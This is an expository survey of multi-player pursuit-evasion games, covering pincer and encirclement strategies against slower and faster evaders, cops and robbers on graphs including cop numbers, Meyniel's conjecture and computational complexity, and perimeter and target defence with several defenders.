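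In a pincer, the evader's best destination is a corner of the safe region, where two Apollonius circles cross and both pursuers arrive together. If a second pursuer starts 10 units from the evader on the opposite side, the evader does best to run at right angles to the line between the pursuers, and it lasts 11.5 time units instead of 20. Pachter and colleagues give the exact condition for a second pursuer to shorten the chase. At α = 0.5, a pursuer directly opposite the first does so if it is less than three times as far from the evader as the first. If the directions to the two pursuers are at right angles, the limit is 1.73 times, and a pursuer directly behind the first never helps.

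When three pursuers corner the evader, its best point is inside the safe region, at the centre of the circle through their positions. Any step away from this centre brings the evader nearer to one of the three, so it waits there for all of them to arrive at once. If the three are evenly spaced 10 units away, the evader is already at the centre. It lasts at least 10 time units if it stands still, but could be caught after 8.7 if it runs straight through the middle of a gap. A fourth pursuer could arrive at the same instant only by coincidence, and it can shorten the chase only by becoming one of the critical pursuers.

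The evader can avoid capture until at least time $T$, whatever the pursuers do. For an equilibrium, the pursuers must also be able to guarantee capture by $T$, and two pursuers can. Weintraub and colleagues use the HJI equation to verify the solution for all starting positions, including when the pursuers have unequal speeds. *Two-on-One Pursuit with a Non-Zero Capture Radius* (Wasz, 2019) adds a capture radius to the game and maps where one pursuer makes the capture alone.

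For three or more pursuers, Pachter and colleagues prove that their pursuit strategy always captures the evader, but acknowledge that it forms a saddle point with the evader's strategy only in part of the state space. Elsewhere the optimal paths may not be straight, and the true value may be larger than $T$. The solved part grows as the evader gets slower. Pachter's talk abstract *Many-on-one pursuit* presents the value as derived without mentioning this restriction, but the detailed analysis supports that result only in the solved part.

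*Area-Optimal Control Strategies for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Pursuit* (2025) extends the cell-shrinking idea to faster pursuers with unequal speeds, which cooperate to reduce the area of the evader's safe region. Reducing this area does not necessarily minimise the capture time $T$, which depends on how far the region extends from the pursuers. A long, thin region can have a small area and still contain a distant point the evader can run to.

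### A faster evader

If α is above 1, the evader can avoid point capture by any number of slower pursuers. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperative Pursuit with Multi-Pursuer and One Faster Free-moving Evader*, cite this result and study pursuers with a positive capture radius instead. Suppose the evader runs in a straight line at an angle θ to the direction of a pursuer. The pursuer can meet it only if $\sin\theta\le 1/\alpha$, since otherwise it cannot match the evader's sideways speed. Each pursuer therefore covers an angle of $2\arcsin(1/\alpha)$, and covering every direction takes

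$$n\ge\frac{\pi}{\arcsin(1/\alpha)}$$

pursuers. At α = 1.25 each covers 106 degrees, so the group needs four. At α = 2 it needs six, and at α = 3 it needs ten.

Fang and colleagues simulated three pursuers that spread out to close the uncovered angles while also approaching the evader. At α = 1.11, they closed the last gap after 9 seconds and then captured an evader that followed a fixed fleeing rule. At α = 1.25, three pursuers always left a gap. In an experiment with wheeled robots, three pursuers caught a slightly faster, human-controlled evader, but the evader slowed down in turns, which gave them an advantage that the model doesn't include.

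Covering all straight headings at one moment guarantees nothing, because the evader can change course and a gap may open later. The spacing of the pursuers can prevent this. Suppose two neighbours are a distance $w$ apart, and the evader, at distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from them, sees them at an angle φ to each other. Then

$$w^2=(r_1-r_2)^2+4r_1r_2\sin^2(\varphi/2)\;\ge\;4\ell^2\sin^2(\varphi/2),$$

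because an evader still at large is at least ℓ from both. If $w\le 2\ell/\alpha$, the angle φ is at most $2\arcsin(1/\alpha)$ and the two pursuers cover everything between them. Fang and colleagues prove that pursuers who start in a closed ring around the evader, with every gap below this limit, can maintain the spacing and capture the evader whatever it does. They illustrate the theorem with twelve pursuers on a ring of radius 10, with ℓ = 3.1 and α = 1.05.

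Their condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Neighbours $2\ell$ apart form a closed fence, since every point on the line between them is within ℓ of one of them. The pursuers can then shrink the ring at any pace while keeping its shape. The evader cannot escape at any speed, and it is caught by the time the ring's radius falls to ℓ, when every point inside is within ℓ of a pursuer. On a ring of radius 10 with ℓ = 3.1, this fence needs 10 pursuers at every speed ratio, while the limit of $2\ell/\alpha$ would require 11 at α = 1.05 and 31 at α = 3.

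Wider rings are harder to analyse. The evader may not be able to escape through a gap of more than $2\ell$, because the pursuers on either side can converge on it while the evader approaches. Hagedorn and Breakwell studied a faster evader that has to pass between two particular pursuers, and the solution involves elliptic functions. The problem is harder when the evader can choose any gap and switch to another on the way. For that case, *Multi-player pursuit-evasion games with one superior evader* (2016) gives "some necessary or sufficient conditions" on the ring, and Fang and colleagues give only sufficient ones.

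Pursuers that cannot catch a faster evader may still want to keep it within range of their sensors. Rubio and Ruiz (2026), in *Escaping two moving sensing disks*, solve this game for two pursuers that can each detect the evader up to a distance $R$. The evader always gets away, and the payoff is how long it takes. After time $T$, a pursuer cannot detect anything farther than $R+T$ from its own starting point. Let $D(T)$ be the distance from the evader's starting point to the nearest place outside both of these enlarged discs. The value of the game is

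$$U=\inf\{T\ge0:\ D(T)<\alpha T\}.$$

The evader's half of the proof is easy, because the evader runs straight to such a place and no pursuer can get near enough in time. Most of the proof is the pursuers' half, which holds for every α above 1 and every starting position. With $R=10$, α = 2, pursuers at (−5, 0) and (5, 0) and the evader at (2, 2), the value is 7.40. The nearer pursuer alone, running straight at the evader, could guarantee only 6.39.

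The strict inequality in the formula covers the case where the evader reaches the gap between the two discs just as it closes. The evader then has to keep running, so a tiny change in the starting position can make the length of the escape jump upward. Rubio and Ruiz give the pursuers explicit instructions when they start at most $2R\sqrt{1-1/\alpha^2}$ apart, which is 17.3 in the example, and for some wider starts. For the remaining positions they prove only that a suitable strategy exists. *Semi-Explicit Solutions to the Prying-Pedestrian Surveillance-Evasion Differential Game* (2026) treats an evader that cannot turn sharply, but its results for two moving pursuers cover only pursuers at most half as fast as the evader.

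## Pursuit on graphs

A chase through streets, corridors or a computer network can be modelled as a game on a graph, a set of points called vertices, some of which are joined by lines called edges. Researchers call the pursuers cops and the evader the robber. The cops choose their starting vertices, and then the robber, who can see them, chooses his. In each round every cop moves to a neighbouring vertex or stays put, and then the robber does the same. The cops win if one of them ever shares a vertex with the robber; otherwise the robber wins.

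The cop number $c(G)$ of a graph $G$ is the smallest number of cops that can force a capture. It is always finite, since placing a cop on every vertex wins at once.

On a path of nine vertices, one cop wins by starting on the middle vertex and always stepping towards the robber, who can't get past her. If he runs to one end and waits, she reaches him in the fourth round.

One cop cannot catch the robber on a cycle of four or more vertices. The robber starts two steps away from her and steps away again whenever she moves next to him. Two cops win by closing in from opposite sides, a one-dimensional version of encirclement in the plane.

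### Graphs that need only a few cops

Kinnersley (2013), in *Cops and Robbers is EXPTIME-complete*, credits Quilliot and, independently, Nowakowski and Winkler with introducing the game and describing the graphs on which one cop wins. Their description comes from the robber's last move, when he is on a vertex $u$, the cop is on $v$, and she can reach him next turn whether he stays or moves. So $v$ must be adjacent to $u$ and to every other neighbour of $u$. A vertex $u$ with such a neighbour $v$ is called a pitfall. On a graph of two or more vertices without a pitfall, the robber always has a safe move against a single cop.

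Deleting a pitfall does not change whether one cop can win. When the robber is on the pitfall $u$, the cop pretends that he is on $v$. Since $v$ has all of $u$'s neighbours, the imaginary robber makes only legal moves. Once the cop catches the imaginary robber, the real one is either on her vertex or next to it. One cop therefore wins exactly when repeatedly deleting pitfalls reduces the graph to a single vertex. *Cop-Win Edge Completion* (2026) calls such graphs dismantlable and notes that a computer can recognise them in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the graph's size. A rectangular street grid has no pitfalls, so one cop cannot win there. If the players may also move diagonally, the grid is dismantlable and one cop is enough.

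Cops can cut off parts of a larger graph by guarding paths. Aigner and Fromme showed that one cop can guard any shortest path $p_0, p_1, \dots, p_m$ between two vertices. If the robber is $j$ steps from $p_0$, let his shadow be $p_j$, or $p_m$ if $j$ is greater than $m$. Each of his moves changes $j$ by at most one, so a cop who has reached the shadow can stay with it. If he steps onto the path, he lands on his own shadow, and she catches him on her next move.

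Aigner and Fromme used this to prove that three cops suffice on every planar graph, meaning a graph that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing edges. As in polygons with holes, two cops confine the robber by guarding paths while the third divides the part of the graph they enclose. *Cop numbers for subclasses of partial cubes* (2026) also cites Schröder's extension to graphs on surfaces with $g$ handles, where $\lfloor 3g/2\rfloor+3$ cops are enough.

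Some planar graphs need all three cops. The edges of a dodecahedron form a planar graph with 20 vertices, each with three neighbours, and no cycle shorter than five. A cop can cover at most one of the robber's three neighbours, since covering two would require a triangle or a cycle of length four, so two cops always leave him a safe move. *The cop number of the flower snarks, and the generalized Petersen graphs* (2026) gives this proof, which is also due to Aigner and Fromme. By the same argument, a graph without triangles or four-cycles in which every vertex has at least $\delta$ neighbours needs at least $\delta$ cops.

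### Meyniel's conjecture

Finite projective planes give graphs that need many cops. One such plane has 91 points and 91 lines, with ten points on every line and ten lines through every point. Its graph has a vertex for each point and each line, and an edge joins each point to every line it lies on. Two points share only one line, so the graph has no four-cycles, and it has no triangles either. It therefore needs at least ten cops for its 182 vertices. For larger planes, this lower bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{n/2}$, where $n$ is the number of vertices.

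Meyniel conjectured in 1985 that $c(G)=O(\sqrt n)$, meaning that some fixed multiple of $\sqrt n$ cops is enough on every connected graph with $n$ vertices. Mathematicians have proved the conjecture for several families, including random graphs and graphs in which any two vertices are at most two steps apart, but it remains open in general.

For years the best general bound was the one that Scott and Sudakov (2010), in *A new bound for the cops and robbers problem*, and independently Lu and Peng, proved:

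$$c(G)\le n\,2^{-(1+o(1))\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

The factor that divides $n$ here grows more slowly than any power of $n$. Even a bound of the form $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$, known as the weak Meyniel conjecture, was out of reach until November 2026. Erde (2026), in *A proof of the weak Meyniel Conjecture*, then showed that

$$c(G)=O(n^{3/4}\ln n).$$

Geneson independently obtained essentially the same bound by similar methods. Erde developed the initial proof strategy with ChatGPT 6.1 Sol.

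Erde's proof first considers a single cop against a robber who picks his whole route at random from a known distribution. The cop predicts where he will be at some later time and goes there early. She then steps backwards along his likely route, updating her prediction after each of his moves, so that the two meet in the middle. If she instead guessed a vertex and waited there, she might have only about one chance in $n$ of being right at a given time.

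The cop's chance of success is at least $2^{-W}$, where $W$ measures, in bits, how much the robber's moves reveal about his later position after she has committed to a prediction. His position contains at most $\log_2 n$ bits. Erde considers $2T+1$ possible timetables for the cop over $T$ rounds. Their values of $W$ add up to little more than $T\log_2 n$ when $T$ is much larger than the graph's diameter $D$ (the greatest distance between two vertices), so at least one timetable has a value of only about half of $\log_2 n$. This gives the cop a chance of about $1/\sqrt n$.

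The cops can use this result to cover all the robber's possible routes, even if he does not move at random. Some plan for the first cop catches him on at least a fraction $p\approx 1/\sqrt n$ of all routes of length $T$. A second cop's plan catches him on the same fraction of the remaining routes, and so on until none are left. If there are $R$ routes, this takes about $(\ln R)/p$ cops, or $O(D\sqrt n\,\ln n\,\ln(\Delta+1))$, where $\Delta$ is the largest number of neighbours of any vertex. Each cop reacts only to the robber's moves and ignores the other cops.

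This bound is poor when $D$ is large, so other cops first guard long shortest paths until the robber is confined to a part of diameter at most $d$. That takes at most $n/(d+1)$ cops. Choosing $d$ near $n^{1/4}$ balances the sizes of the two groups and gives a total of about $n^{3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. If the graph's diameter is at most a power of $\ln n$, no cops need to guard paths, and Meyniel's conjecture holds up to logarithmic factors.

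### Deciding whether k cops can win

For a particular graph and $k$ cops, a computer can solve the game exactly by working backwards. A position consists of everyone's vertices and whose turn it is, so there are at most $2n^{k+1}$ positions. The program labels positions as wins for the cops in these steps:

1. Label every position in which a cop shares the robber's vertex.
2. Label a position with the cops to move if at least one of their moves leads to a labelled position.
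3. Label a position with the robber to move if all his moves, including staying put, lead to labelled positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new labels appear.

The cops can force a win if they have a starting placement that gives a labelled position wherever the robber starts. From an unlabelled position, the robber can answer any move by the cops by moving to another unlabelled position, so he can escape for ever. The program therefore solves the game of kind. If it also records how many moves each labelled position is from capture, it solves the game of degree in which the payoff is the time to capture.

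The number of moves to check grows quickly with the number of cops. The cops can move one after another within their turn without affecting who wins, because the robber waits for all of them. On a graph with $n$ vertices, each position then has at most $n$ moves to check, and the total for $k$ cops is at most $(k+1)n^{k+2}$. For 100 vertices, this bound is 300 million moves with two cops and 600 trillion with five.

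Optimal play can also take many rounds. *A tight lower bound for the capture time*, by Brandt, Emek and colleagues, and *Bounds on the length of a game of Cops and Robbers* (2017) independently prove that for any fixed $k\ge2$ there are graphs with $n$ vertices on which $k$ cops can win but need on the order of $n^{k+1}$ rounds. When a single cop can win, the number of rounds needed grows at most linearly in $n$.

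For fixed $k$ the labelling algorithm runs in polynomial time. Kinnersley proved that the problem is EXPTIME-complete when $k$ is part of the input, confirming a 1995 conjecture by Goldstein and Reingold. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and they provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so no such algorithm can compute the cop number. Kinnersley's proof converts a known EXPTIME-complete game on logical formulas into a chase in which only one cop may move per turn, and then into the ordinary game.

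Brandt, Pettie and Uitto (2018), in *Fine-grained Lower Bounds on Cops and Robbers*, looked for more precise lower bounds on the running time, using two assumptions about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula with $m$ true-or-false variables can be made true. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), this takes exponential time even when each clause, or condition, involves only three variables. Under the strong version (SETH), as clauses get longer, no algorithm does substantially better than trying all $2^m$ assignments of true and false.

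Their construction splits the formula's $m$ variables into $k$ groups, one for each cop. Each of the roughly $2^{m/k}$ ways to assign values to a group becomes a vertex in the cops' zone, while vertices in the robber's zone stand for clauses. If the cops can choose vertices whose assignments together satisfy the formula, they cover the robber's whole zone and win. Otherwise, the robber always has an uncovered neighbour to move to. The graph has about $k\,2^{m/k}$ vertices, so deciding the game in time $n^{k-\delta}$ for some $\delta>0$ would mean deciding satisfiability in time roughly $2^{(1-\delta/k)m}$, which would contradict SETH.

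OpenAI's AI refuted ETH in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and SETH fell with it. Three of Brandt and colleagues' lower bounds lose their support:

| Problem | Lower bound on running time | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Do $k$ cops win, for fixed $k\ge2$? | about $n^k$ | SETH |
| What is the cop number? | $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$ | ETH |
| Is the cop number at most $g(n)$, for suitable $g$ growing more slowly than $\sqrt n$? | $2^{\Omega(g(n))}$ | ETH |

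The construction is still correct, but it no longer rules out a fast algorithm for the chase. The refutation does not provide such an algorithm, because the construction turns formulas into graphs, not the reverse. The bounds may still be true, but they now need another argument.

Kinnersley's theorem assumes neither hypothesis, so it still holds, as do the earlier proofs that the problem is NP-hard and PSPACE-hard. But it is less precise about the running time, and Brandt and colleagues calculate that its chain of reductions could give a lower bound of $2^{\Omega(n^{1/5})}$ at best. Erde's theorem gives an upper bound by limiting how many cops the labelling algorithm has to try, so that the algorithm finds the cop number in time $2^{O(n^{3/4}\log^2 n)}$. If Meyniel's conjecture is true, this bound falls to $2^{O(\sqrt n\log n)}$.

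### Cops who take the shortest path

A greedy cop always steps along a shortest path to the robber. This is enough to win on a tree (a connected graph without cycles), but on a cycle two greedy cops can end up chasing the robber in the same direction, so that the second cop doesn't help.

If two greedy cops start on the same vertex of a 20-vertex cycle and the robber starts two steps clockwise from them, both cops follow him clockwise and he keeps his lead indefinitely. From the same position, the cops could catch him by the tenth round if one of them went counterclockwise. If they start on opposite sides of the cycle, they need only five rounds.

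Greedy cops also fail from most random starts. If they begin at most seven steps apart, which happens 75% of the time when each starts on a random vertex, a robber who starts just ahead of both escapes forever. If they begin nine or ten steps apart (15% of the time), they approach him from opposite sides and catch him. If they begin eight steps apart (10%), the outcome depends on which way a cop turns when both routes to the robber are equally long. Cops who coordinate win from all these starts.

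Even when one cop is enough, how she chooses between equally short paths can matter. An example is the graph formed by adding a central vertex to the cycle and joining it to all the others. A cop who starts in the centre wins in the first round. If she starts on the rim, two steps behind the robber, one shortest path to him goes through the centre and another follows the rim. She catches him in the second round if she goes through the centre, but never catches him if she always follows the rim.

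### Cops who want the capture for themselves

So far it has not mattered which cop makes the capture. Now suppose the cop who catches the robber gets 1 point and the other gets nothing. Two cops stand on vertex A of a four-vertex cycle ABCD, and the robber stands opposite on C. If one cop moves to B, the robber can't escape, but he can choose which cop catches him. He can stay on C and be caught by the cop on B, or move to D and be caught by the cop on A.

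If the robber always steps away from the cop that moved, neither cop has a reason to move first. All three players can then stay where they are for ever. This is a Nash equilibrium because no player gains by changing strategy alone, although two cops with a common goal would win in two rounds. The standoff requires that the cop who does not make the capture gets nothing. If she received any share of the reward, however small, she would do better to move in than to wait.

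Konstantinidis and Kehagias study games of this kind, which they call Selfish Cops and Active Robber. They prove that an equilibrium always exists, but find that competing cops may catch the robber later than cooperating ones would, or not at all.

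## Several defenders guarding a target against one attacker

Against a slower attacker, a second defender shrinks the attacker's dominance region to the overlap of two Apollonius circles, as in the game of two cutters and a fugitive ship. If each circle crosses the border but their overlap does not, the two defenders together can stop an attacker that would get past either of them alone.

With the border from the earlier example and α = 0.75, a defender at (3, 0) cannot stop an attacker at (0, 3). The attacker's circle extends 0.42 units below the border, and the attacker can reach any border point between $x=-6.28$ and $x=-1.43$ first. A second defender at (−3, 0), acting alone, would leave the attacker the mirror-image stretch, from $x=1.43$ to $x=6.28$. The two stretches do not overlap, so the attacker cannot reach any border point before both defenders. The lowest point of the overlap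 between the attacker's two circles is (0, 0.69), where the circles cross. Under best play all three players run there, the attacker covering 2.31 units and each defender 3.08.

The attacker can always get that close, because neither defender can reach the crossing point first. The defenders can stop the attacker from getting any closer, except perhaps by a small margin, if each uses a one-on-one rule to confine it to that defender's circle. Neither defender needs to know what the other is doing, so they cooperate only by pursuing the same attacker.

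The barrier for a lone defender on the border is a V, and the defender can stop attackers that start above both arms. With two defenders, the inner arms of their Vs cross at (0, 3.40). Neither defender alone can stop an attacker that starts in the triangle below this point, but together they can stop one that starts in the tip of the triangle, above an arc of radius 3α = 2.25 centred on the midpoint between the defenders. The arc touches the two arms at (±1.69, 1.49), and the tip makes up about a seventh of the triangle's area.

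The gain is much larger when the players have nearly equal speeds. At α = 1, a lone defender can stop only an attacker directly opposite it, but the pair can keep out any attacker that starts between them and more than 3 units from the midpoint.

Yan, Shi and Zhong's *Reach-Avoid Games with Two Defenders and One Attacker* (2019) analyses the two-defender barrier on a rectangular field. Their *Task Assignment for Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games in Convex Domains via Analytical Barriers* (2019) gives the barrier for any convex field divided by a straight border, including when defenders start behind the border. A defender behind the border affects the barrier in the same way as its mirror image in front, because the two are equally far from every border point.

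### How many defenders can matter

Yan and colleagues prove that if any group of equally fast defenders can stop an attacker from reaching a straight border, then one or two of them can do it alone. They show this by building the barrier piece by piece. At each barrier point, the attacker's best crossing point is either nearest to one defender or equally near to two neighbouring defenders, so no third defender affects that piece.

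The border stretches in the example lead to the same result. For each defender, there is an interval of the border that the attacker can reach before that defender, and the attacker gets through if all these intervals share a point. If they don't, the interval that starts farthest to the right begins after the end of the one that ends farthest to the left. These two intervals do not overlap, so the two corresponding defenders are enough to stop the attacker.

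Ten defenders can form 1,023 different groups, but only the 10 individuals and 45 pairs need checking against each attacker, which saves a lot of computation. Adding defenders still enlarges the area in which the team can stop an attacker, because different pairs cover different parts of the border.

When the border is a plane in three-dimensional space, each defender leaves the attacker a disc instead of an interval. Three discs can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point, so a third defender can be necessary. By Helly's theorem, if every three of a finite collection of convex sets in the plane share a point, then all of them do, so a fourth defender is never necessary. Yan and colleagues report the same limit of three for faster defenders with different speeds and capture radii. *Guarding a Subspace in High-Dimensional Space with Two Defenders and One Attacker* (Yan, Shi and Zhong,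 2019) solves the two-defender game in spaces of higher dimension.

In one example where all three defenders are needed, they are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 3 units in the border plane, and the attacker starts directly above the centre. At α = 0.75, one defender can stop the attacker only if it starts at least 3.40 units above the plane. This minimum height falls to 2.59 units with two defenders and 2.25 with all three. An attacker starting at 2.4 units can therefore beat any two defenders but not all three.

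Helly's theorem extends both limits to any convex target on open ground. In the plane, if the target and the attacker's circles have no point in common, then some three of these sets have no point in common. The circles all contain the attacker, so one of the three sets must be the target. The other two are circles, and the two defenders they belong to are enough to guard the target.

### Defenders who must stay on the perimeter

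Ground vehicles guarding a building cannot drive through it. *Perimeter-defense Game on Arbitrary Convex Shapes* (Shishika and Kumar, 2019) studies defenders that can move only along the edge of a convex target, while the attacker moves freely outside.

Start with one defender, whose speed is 1. Suppose it runs counterclockwise while the attacker runs straight to a perimeter point $s$. With $\ell(s)$ for the defender's distance to $s$ along the perimeter, the attacker's margin is

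$$J(s)=\ell(s)-\frac{\|A-s\|}{\alpha}.$$

If the margin is positive, it is the distance the defender still has to run when the attacker arrives. The margin is largest where the attacker's path meets a smooth perimeter at an angle of $\arccos\alpha$. A very slow attacker should therefore head for the nearest point, and an attacker as fast as the defender should head for a point where its path is tangent to the perimeter.

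A clockwise run gives a second margin in the same way. The relevant margin depends on whether the attacker is to the defender's left or right, and the barrier is the set of positions where that margin is zero. If the margin is positive, the attacker wins by heading for the corresponding point and switching to the other point whenever the attacker changes sides. Otherwise the defender wins by running towards the attacker's side at full speed. This lowers the margin at rate 1, and the attacker, moving at speed α, can raise it no faster. Once the attacker is directly in front of the defender, with equal margins on both sides, the defender can stay in front of it, so the attacker can reach the perimeter only where the defender is standing.

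On open ground, the attacker needs a target point that it can reach first. When the defender has to go around the target, the attacker can sometimes win without such a point. Suppose the target is a round building of radius 1, the players have equal speed, and the defender is on the side opposite the attacker. If the attacker starts less than 4.14 units from the centre, it can run straight to the nearest point and get there first. If it starts farther out, the defender can reach any given point first by choosing the right direction around the building, but the attacker still wins from anywhere within 4.60 units of the centre.

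If the attacker starts 4.4 units out and heads for a grazing point 4.28 units away, a defender that chases it round the building has to run 4.48 units. The defender would have to run only 1.80 units the other way, but the attacker would then switch to the grazing point on its other side, and the defender would again have the long way to run. Shishika and Kumar explain that the defender has to protect a whole region, and that the region also blocks the defender's path.

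With two defenders, the attacker also has to consider the midpoint of the perimeter between them, the point farthest from both. Let $w$ be its distance from each defender. Shishika and Kumar show that the barrier against the pair consists of one barrier curve from each defender, joined where necessary by an arc of radius $\alpha w$ around the midpoint. The paired-defence region lies outside this barrier, where the attacker would beat either defender alone but loses to the two together.

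From there the defenders win with a pincer move, running towards each other at full speed. Each defender's distance $w$ from the midpoint falls at rate 1, so the radius $\alpha w$ falls at rate α, the attacker's top speed. The attacker therefore cannot get inside the shrinking circle. The paired-defence region disappears by the time the defenders meet, so before then the attacker must have entered the area where one of them can stop it alone.

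The defenders in the border example can use the same move without leaving the border. If the attacker runs straight down from (0, 3), then after 1.05 time units it is at (0, 2.21) and the defenders are at (±1.95, 0). Either defender can then stop it alone, which frees the other to deal with another attacker.

These strategies also form an equilibrium in a game of degree. When the attacker can get through, the payoff is its distance along the perimeter from the nearest defender when it arrives. An attacker that instead wants to arrive as soon as possible should run to the nearest perimeter point if that point is safe, and otherwise accept a smaller margin for a shorter route.

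### Defenders around a circle

When an attacker tries to get out of a circle, the target surrounds the attacker and is not convex, so the limit of two useful defenders no longer applies. The version with one defender is the well-known lady in the lake puzzle, in which a swimmer tries to get ashore before a man running round the lake can catch her.

Let the circle have radius 1, with the attacker starting at the centre and $N$ defenders evenly spaced around the edge. The defenders are $k=1/\alpha$ times as fast as the attacker. Yan, Shi and Zhong (2017), in *Escape-avoid games with multiple defenders along a fixed circular orbit*, consider defenders that keep this even spacing throughout the game, so that they all move round the circle together. The slowest speed at which such a formation can hold the attacker solves

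$$\frac{\pi}{N}+\arccos\frac1k=\sqrt{k^2-1}.$$

The formula comes from the attacker's best escape. The attacker can circle faster than the defenders can turn the formation when it is within $1/k$ of the centre, so it can reach radius $1/k$ opposite the middle of a gap, where the nearest defenders are an angle of $\pi/N$ away on either side. It then leaves the inner circle along a tangent, away from the approaching defender. At unit speed, the attacker covers this path in $\sqrt{1-1/k^2}$ time units and moves a further angle of $\arccos(1/k)$ round the centre. The chasing defender has to cover both angles, which takes $(\pi/N+\arccos(1/k))/k$ time units. Setting the two times equal and multiplying by $k$ gives the formula.

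For one defender the solution is 4.60, which matches the value in *Escaping a Polygon* (2020). The starting distance in the round building example is also 4.60, because the same equation applies to an equally fast attacker outside the circle. An attacker that ran straight out from the inner circle would escape only if $k$ were below $1+\pi$, or 4.14.

*Duck and Fox* proves that no other route does better against one defender, and the argument works for a formation too. Let θ be the angle between the attacker and the chasing defender, and $r$ the attacker's distance from the centre. Outside the inner circle, the sum

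$$\theta+\sqrt{k^2r^2-1}-\arccos\frac{1}{kr}$$

cannot rise while the defender runs at full speed. When the attacker leaves the inner circle the last two terms cancel, so the sum is at most $\pi/N$. At the edge, θ can therefore be positive only if $\pi/N$ is greater than $\sqrt{k^2-1}-\arccos(1/k)$.

The classical analysis of the Lady in the Lake game leaves the players' strategies undefined in a large set of positions. Von Moll and Pachter (2024) define the missing strategies in *Complete Solution of the Lady in the Lake Scenario*, so the solution now covers play from a general starting position.

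Keeping the formation is an expensive restriction, because it prevents two neighbours from closing in on the attacker together. Suppose that each defender instead guards its own share of the circle, an arc of length $2\pi/N$. For every point $p$ of the arc, the defender must be no farther from $p$ along the circle than $k$ times the attacker's distance to $p$. Each of these conditions allows an interval of positions. Any two of the intervals overlap if $k$ is at least the length of the arc divided by the straight-line distance between its ends,

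$$k\ge\frac{\pi/N}{\sin(\pi/N)}.$$

As with the intervals on the border, they then all share at least one point. The defender can stay at one end of the shared stretch, because that end never moves more than $k$ times as fast as the attacker. Whenever the attacker reaches the arc, the defender meets it there.

| Number of defenders | Speed needed in a fixed formation | Speed that is enough with separate arcs |
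|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | – |
| 2 | 2.97 | 1.57 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 2.12 | 1.11 |

For two defenders, 1.57 (exactly π/2) is also the lowest speed that works. Wherever they stand, some point on the edge is at least a quarter of the circle from both, and the attacker can run straight to it from the centre. A second defender lowers the speed needed from 4.60 to 1.57 if the two can move independently, but only to 2.97 if they must stay opposite each other.

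### When the attacker is faster

If the attacker is faster than the defenders, it can reach every point outside a circle around a given defender before that defender can. This region is not convex, so the limits of two and three defenders no longer follow. Shishika and Kumar note that defenders on a perimeter cannot keep a faster attacker out if capture requires meeting it exactly. Slower defenders need a capture radius or favourable terrain.

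Fu and Liu (2023), in *Defending a Target Area With a Slower Defender*, identify two situations in which even a single defender slower than the attacker may succeed. In a bounded field, the defender may trap the attacker in a corner. If the target is small, the defender may keep the attacker out indefinitely by circling the target, because its path around the target is much shorter than the attacker's.

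In *Escape from an Orbiting Pursuer with a Nonzero Capture Radius*, Mora, Casbeer and colleagues (2023) return to the circle with a slower defender on the edge. A single defender can never guarantee capture, so they calculate which straight escape routes it can block. If the attacker starts at the centre and the defender is half as fast, with a capture radius of half the circle's radius, their formula gives a blocked angle of about 58 degrees on each side of the defender. Four such defenders could block every straight route from the centre, but, as on open ground, that alone does not guarantee capture.

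*An Isochron-Based Solution to the Target Defense Game Against a Faster Invader* (Fu and Liu, 2022) presents a strategy for two defenders on open ground that uses isochrons, curves connecting positions with the same time to capture. The defenders move to push the attacker onto curves with shorter times as efficiently as possible. Fu and Liu prove this strategy optimal in a special case with a capture radius of zero. Their earlier *Guarding a Territory Against an Intelligent Intruder* (2020) takes a dominance-region strategy that is optimal against slower attackers, extends it to faster ones and tests it on small drones.

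An exact condition exists for slow defenders on a cylinder. Otte and Groß (2026), in *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder*, let $n$ defenders move along a closed boundary of length $C$, each blocking a stretch of length $d$. The attacker is faster than the defenders, and the longest boundary they can hold is

$$C_{\max}=d\left(n+\frac{2(n-1)}{\alpha-1}\right).$$

The defender blocking the attacker runs alongside it to delay its escape, while the others run the opposite way so that the next one arrives in time to take over. If the defenders move at speed 1 and the attacker at speed $\alpha$, the attacker needs $d/(\alpha-1)$ time units to gain a distance $d$ on the defender beside it. In that time, two defenders running towards each other close a gap of $2d/(\alpha-1)$, so the gap between them can be no larger than this.

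Four defenders that each block one unit of a boundary can hold 10 units against an attacker twice as fast as they are, and 7 units against one three times as fast. Against an extremely fast attacker, they can hold little more than the 4 units they cover standing still.

An attacker that keeps circling in one direction shows why no other defence can hold a longer boundary. It passes each defender's stretch in at most $d/(\alpha-1)$ time units. That defender must then meet it from the front again, which takes at least $(C-d)/(\alpha+1)$. For $n$ defenders to block the attacker continuously, the blocking time of all $n$ must add up to at least one full cycle:

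$$\frac{nd}{\alpha-1}\ge\frac{d}{\alpha-1}+\frac{C-d}{\alpha+1}.$$

Solving this for $C$ gives the formula of Otte and Groß.

The paper derives the formula only for an attacker that starts right next to the boundary, at a guarded point, with the defenders already in their best positions. It adds that the result extends to attackers that start higher up, because turning towards the boundary reduces their sideways speed. This is correct if the defenders are well placed relative to the boundary point directly below the attacker, since they can respond to its sideways movement as if it were already at that point. If they start out of position, the outcome also depends on how long the attacker takes to reach the boundary, which the formula does not include. The cylinder also approximates a round perimeter well only when the attacker's way round is about as long as the defenders'.

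## Matching each attacker to one defender

When several attackers approach at once, the defenders also have to decide who goes after whom. Chen and colleagues split the team game into one-on-one games and combine the results in three steps:

1. For every defender and every attacker, work out who would win if the two were alone on the field.
2. Draw a graph with a point for each player, and join a defender to an attacker whenever the defender would win.
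3. Find a maximum matching, the largest set of such pairs in which no player appears twice.

Each matched defender then plays its one-on-one strategy against its attacker and ignores everyone else. The attacker's teammates cannot block or slow the defender in this model, so $m$ pairs guarantee that the defenders stop at least $m$ attackers.

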